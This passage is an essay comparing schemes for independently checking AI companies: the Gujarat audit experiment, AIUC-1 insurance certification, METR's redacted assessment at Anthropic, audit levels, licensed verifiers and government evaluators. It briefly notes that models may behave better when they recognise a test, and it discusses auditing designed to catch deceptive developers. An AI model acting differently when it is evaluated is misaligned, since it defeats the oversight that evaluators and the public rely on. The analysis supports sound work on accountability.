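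Suppose an auditor reports 140 milligrams of particulates per cubic metre, just under the limit of 150. The repeat measurement is 220, and the standard deviation is 100, so Δ is −0.8. A single gap like this could be innocent, because a chimney's output changes from week to week. Over many readings, innocent differences tend to cancel out, but a habit of reporting low readings pulls the average Δ below zero.

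The repeat readings showed how unreliable the ordinary audits were. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, when 59% did. Across all pollutants, the results near the end of the second year were:

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | about 84% | about 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the repeats | about 56% | about 62% |
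| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform therefore removed about 80% of the false passes. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly under the reformed one. This suggests the reform changed how auditors behaved rather than just attracting better ones.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Those plants faced the greatest risk from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. Honest audits might have reduced pollution much less if nobody had been able to act on them.

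The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed, though Duflo and colleagues found non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. The money for the central pool was raised for the study, so a permanent scheme would need another source, such as a levy on the plants. Duflo and colleagues knew of no earlier reform that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the researchers later promoted their findings to Indian agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency.

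### Which parts would work for AI

Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common pool would suit SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates well, because many firms can do the work. Auditors who cannot lose a client by being strict have less reason to rubber-stamp reports, as Delve's auditors allegedly did. The approach is harder to apply to the leading AI developers, because only a handful of organisations can evaluate the most advanced models, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. Random assignment would keep sending the same few evaluators back to the same few companies.

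Repeat checks and pay for accuracy require something that a second team can measure again.

| Claim | Can a second team check it? |
|---|---|
| A fixed version of a model complies with 1% of hazardous requests | Yes, with new requests of the same kind |
| A company closes leavers' accounts on time | Yes, with a new sample of records |
| A model fails once in 100,000 requests | Only with a very large test |
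| A company's plan for controlling a dangerous model is adequate | Not in the same way, because two honest experts may disagree |

If an auditor reports that a model complied with 1% of 1,000 hazardous requests and a second team gets 4% on another 1,000, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But if the true rate is one in 100,000, both teams will almost certainly see no failures, and the second team could not tell a careful auditor from one who had never run the test.

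AI is easier to check than a chimney in one respect, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model that the auditor tested. Repeating the tests on that copy catches dishonest auditors, but it misses models that behave better when they recognise a test, because the original and repeat tests would give the same misleading result. Gujarat's plants could mislead auditors in a similar way, since they knew when the auditor was coming and could switch on their filters for the day. The unannounced repeat visits dealt with this, and the closest equivalent for AI is to check a sample of real conversations.

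### AIUC-1 and the insurer's losses

Insurance could also make a wrong verdict expensive for the assessor. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also arranges insurance for such agents. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An outside auditor reviews the company's controls, and testers attack the agent, for example by trying to make it leak customers' data. The certificate lasts a year, but testers repeat the technical tests at least every three months. An AIUC-1 certificate therefore gives more information about how a product behaves than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does.

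The company that sells the agent pays for the certificate and the insurance, so this is still an issuer-pays scheme. But while an ordinary certifier keeps its fees even if it passes unsafe agents, here somebody on the assessor's side may have to pay for the agent's mistakes. Suppose an insurer expects 1% of certified agents to cause a $2 million claim each year. It expects to pay out an average of $20,000 per policy and charges $30,000. If the tests are too easy and the true rate is 3%, it will pay out an average of $60,000 and lose $30,000 per policy.

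This incentive is strong only if the body that sets the tests bears some of the losses. If it earns a commission while another insurer pays the claims, it profits from every extra certificate, much as TRUSTe did, and the insurer would have to monitor it.

Policy limits also weaken the incentive. An insurer that owes at most $5 million has no financial reason to distinguish a $5 million accident from a $5 billion one. It also doesn't pay for harm that nobody traces to the agent. Insurance is therefore a better guide to ordinary business losses, such as a customer service agent promising refunds it shouldn't, than to catastrophes.

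AIUC compares its approach to that of the American fire insurers that backed Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s to test electrical products. Those insurers could count fires, but AI insurers have had little time to count losses, since AIUC-1 dates only from 2025. In the example above, an insurer with 100 policies should expect three claims a year instead of one, but would still have a 19% chance of seeing one or none. After such a year, it might lower its prices and take the result as proof that its tests worked.

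Premiums and claims do not yet show whether AIUC-1 makes agents safer. A discount for certified agents would show only that an insurer trusts the certificate. Comparing claims per million tasks between agents that barely passed and agents that barely failed would give better evidence. Insurers would have to insure some agents that failed and publish the results, which few would do voluntarily.

### METR inside Anthropic

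METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, had unusual access to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, when its staff examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This matters for safety because a company whose models improve faster has less time to find their dangers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received permission to try the models themselves.

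METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. One of its main sources, a combined index of benchmark scores, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

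METR also compared its findings with Anthropic's public statements. In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but said it had not yet reached a factor of two. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was consistent with 1.97, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3.

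METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said this conclusion was based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

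Outsiders cannot check METR's main conclusion. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. This is a serious reason, because publishing such information could increase the risk METR was studying, but a company that wanted to hide an embarrassing number would give the same reason.

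The terms of the assessment were a mixture of independence and dependence.

| Question | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Who chose the scope? | METR controlled its methods, but Anthropic could refuse requests and dropped one planned check |
| Who paid? | METR took no money from Anthropic but used free tokens, the units in which AI companies sell access to their models |
| Who controlled the conclusions? | METR |
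| Who controlled the published evidence? | Anthropic, though METR could say when redactions mattered |

The check Anthropic dropped covered how it divides its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion on this, so the decision does not show that Anthropic was hiding a bad result. The decision is still awkward because Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the allocation of computing power as one of three things the public should be able to track, and says that outside evaluators will monitor such figures.

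METR had agreed to weaker terms in an earlier pilot with several developers, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Any company could withdraw partway through, and METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication but did not ask for their approval.

### Whether METR is independent enough

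SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and METR works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. It has only about 35 employees. It accepts tokens, which are worth money, and some of its funding came from a programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time. SE Gyges considers the social ties the most serious of these problems and Anthropic's control over access the least.

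METR's record seems to weaken several of these objections. METR (2026) said in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. In November it also criticised the August report. An evaluator afraid to upset its host would probably have been gentler. Anthropic also has little financial hold over METR, which raised commitments of about $71 million in six months in 2026. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

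The objection about access is harder to answer. METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic widened METR's access in mid-October, two weeks before the assessment ended. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's team now has company equipment and workspace, but Anthropic can still require it to redact some sensitive findings.

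A second evaluator, such as a government institute, could check METR's conclusion, much as auditors' pollution readings were rechecked in Gujarat. To keep secrets from being published, it could read the full evidence and report only whether it agreed with METR. This would be less precise than remeasuring a chimney's emissions, because much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, but it would show whether the conclusion depended on the evaluator.

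Anthropic has also hired an evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that the consultancy Accenture will place staff inside the company to attack its newest models and test its safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it is a customer and business partner of the company it assesses. Gartner's analysts had a similar conflict when they rated vendors that bought their advice.

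Anthropic acknowledged the problem and said that pooled or government money would be better, but that neither was available yet. A month later, it wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators need independence and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. The Gujarat experiment suggests that a pool can be simple. Developers could pay into a fund controlled by an outside body, which could also choose the evaluators. Any developer could propose this to its rivals without waiting for a law.

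### Frontier AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes giving auditors routine inside access to AI developers. The auditors would use confidential information to check whether a developer's safety and security claims are true and whether its practices meet relevant standards. The paper came from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit that Brundage leads.

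Because "audit" can mean anything from a week of prompting a model to months of work inside a company, the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, close to the best current practice. At Level 2, auditors see more of the company and rely less on what it tells them. Levels 3 and 4 require increasingly strong evidence, and Level 4 adds continuous verification designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors. The paper recommends Level 1 as a general starting point and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

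The levels would let a buyer ask how deeply the auditor looked as well as whether the company passed. METR's assessment examined one question in depth, but Anthropic could refuse requests for evidence, so METR could not have ruled out deception.

The paper favours disclosing financial ties and looking for payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on their clients, but it does not propose a single replacement for issuer-pays. It also cannot make anyone liable, because a developer that volunteers for an audit negotiates the contract. The main objection is that a Level 4 audit needs methods that do not yet fully exist and people whom AI companies would also like to hire. Until Level 4 audits are feasible, developers may advertise a Level 1 audit to readers who do not know that there are three higher levels.

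### Licensed private verifiers

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark propose that governments license private regulators and require AI developers to buy their services. The government would set the required results, such as a maximum accident rate, and the private regulators would compete to find the best way to achieve them. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such a system would regulate.

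The developer would choose and pay its verifier. The verifier would get access as a condition of doing business, and the government could revoke the verifier's licence if it performed badly. Competition might produce better tests than a government department could, and private bodies could update them faster.

California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have given developers certified by a licensed body a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by their models. This would have encouraged companies to take part, but it would also have given victims less reason to sue, and lawsuits are one way that errors by a developer or its verifier are discovered.

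Gujarat's ordinary system is a strong argument against relying on licences. Its auditors were certified, the state could disqualify them, and they competed for clients, partly by being cheap and lenient. False passes made up 29% of their readings. Hadfield and Clark answer that the government would judge verifiers by results. That works where results are visible, as with car accidents, but much less well for a rare catastrophe or for harm that nobody traces to a model. A licensing law could add what Gujarat's ordinary system lacked by assigning verifiers at random and paying another team to repeat some of their tests.

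### Government evaluators inside companies

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would also create a Commerce Department regulator that could block dangerous models. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The bill has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

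Government evaluators would not need a developer's business or its permission to return, which addresses the main weakness of METR's position. The liability rule would also give developers a reason to fix problems that the evaluators miss, because they would have to pay for harm. Taxpayers would presumably fund the evaluators, though a levy on developers could fund them without letting each company choose its own evaluator.

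The usual comparison is with bank examiners, some of whom work inside the largest banks. Their record shows that access alone does not prevent failures. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. AI evaluators would have less experience than bank examiners and no equivalent of a balance sheet. Governments would also struggle to match AI companies' salaries, and an administration that wanted to protect or punish a particular company could put pressure on the evaluators. Publishing the evaluators' findings, with redactions reviewed by someone other than the developer, would make such pressure harder to hide.

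### The schemes compared

| Scheme | What does it measure? | Who pays? | Can the assessed party adapt without becoming safer? | What happens when the verdict is wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reformed audits in Gujarat | Pollutants in air and water | A central pool | Partly, by running filters on audit days | Repeat readings can expose the error, and the auditor earns less |
| AIUC-1 | An agent's controls and its behaviour under attack | The agent's seller | Partly, by tuning the agent to familiar tests | An insurer pays the claims its policy covers |
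| METR at Anthropic | The speed of AI research and the company's account of its risks | METR's donors, with free tokens from Anthropic | Possibly, by refusing requests or narrowing the scope | METR loses credibility, but redactions make errors hard to find |
| Frontier AI audits | Safety claims, systems and practices | Not settled | Less easily at the higher levels | Depends on the contract, unless a law adds penalties |
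| Licensed verifiers | Results or standards that the government sets | The developer | Yes, if it can choose a lenient verifier | The government can revoke the licence |
| Government evaluators | Models and the developer's internal work | Presumably taxpayers | Less easily, because evaluators see work in progress | The evaluators lose no fee, but under the draft Act the developer is liable for harm to third parties |
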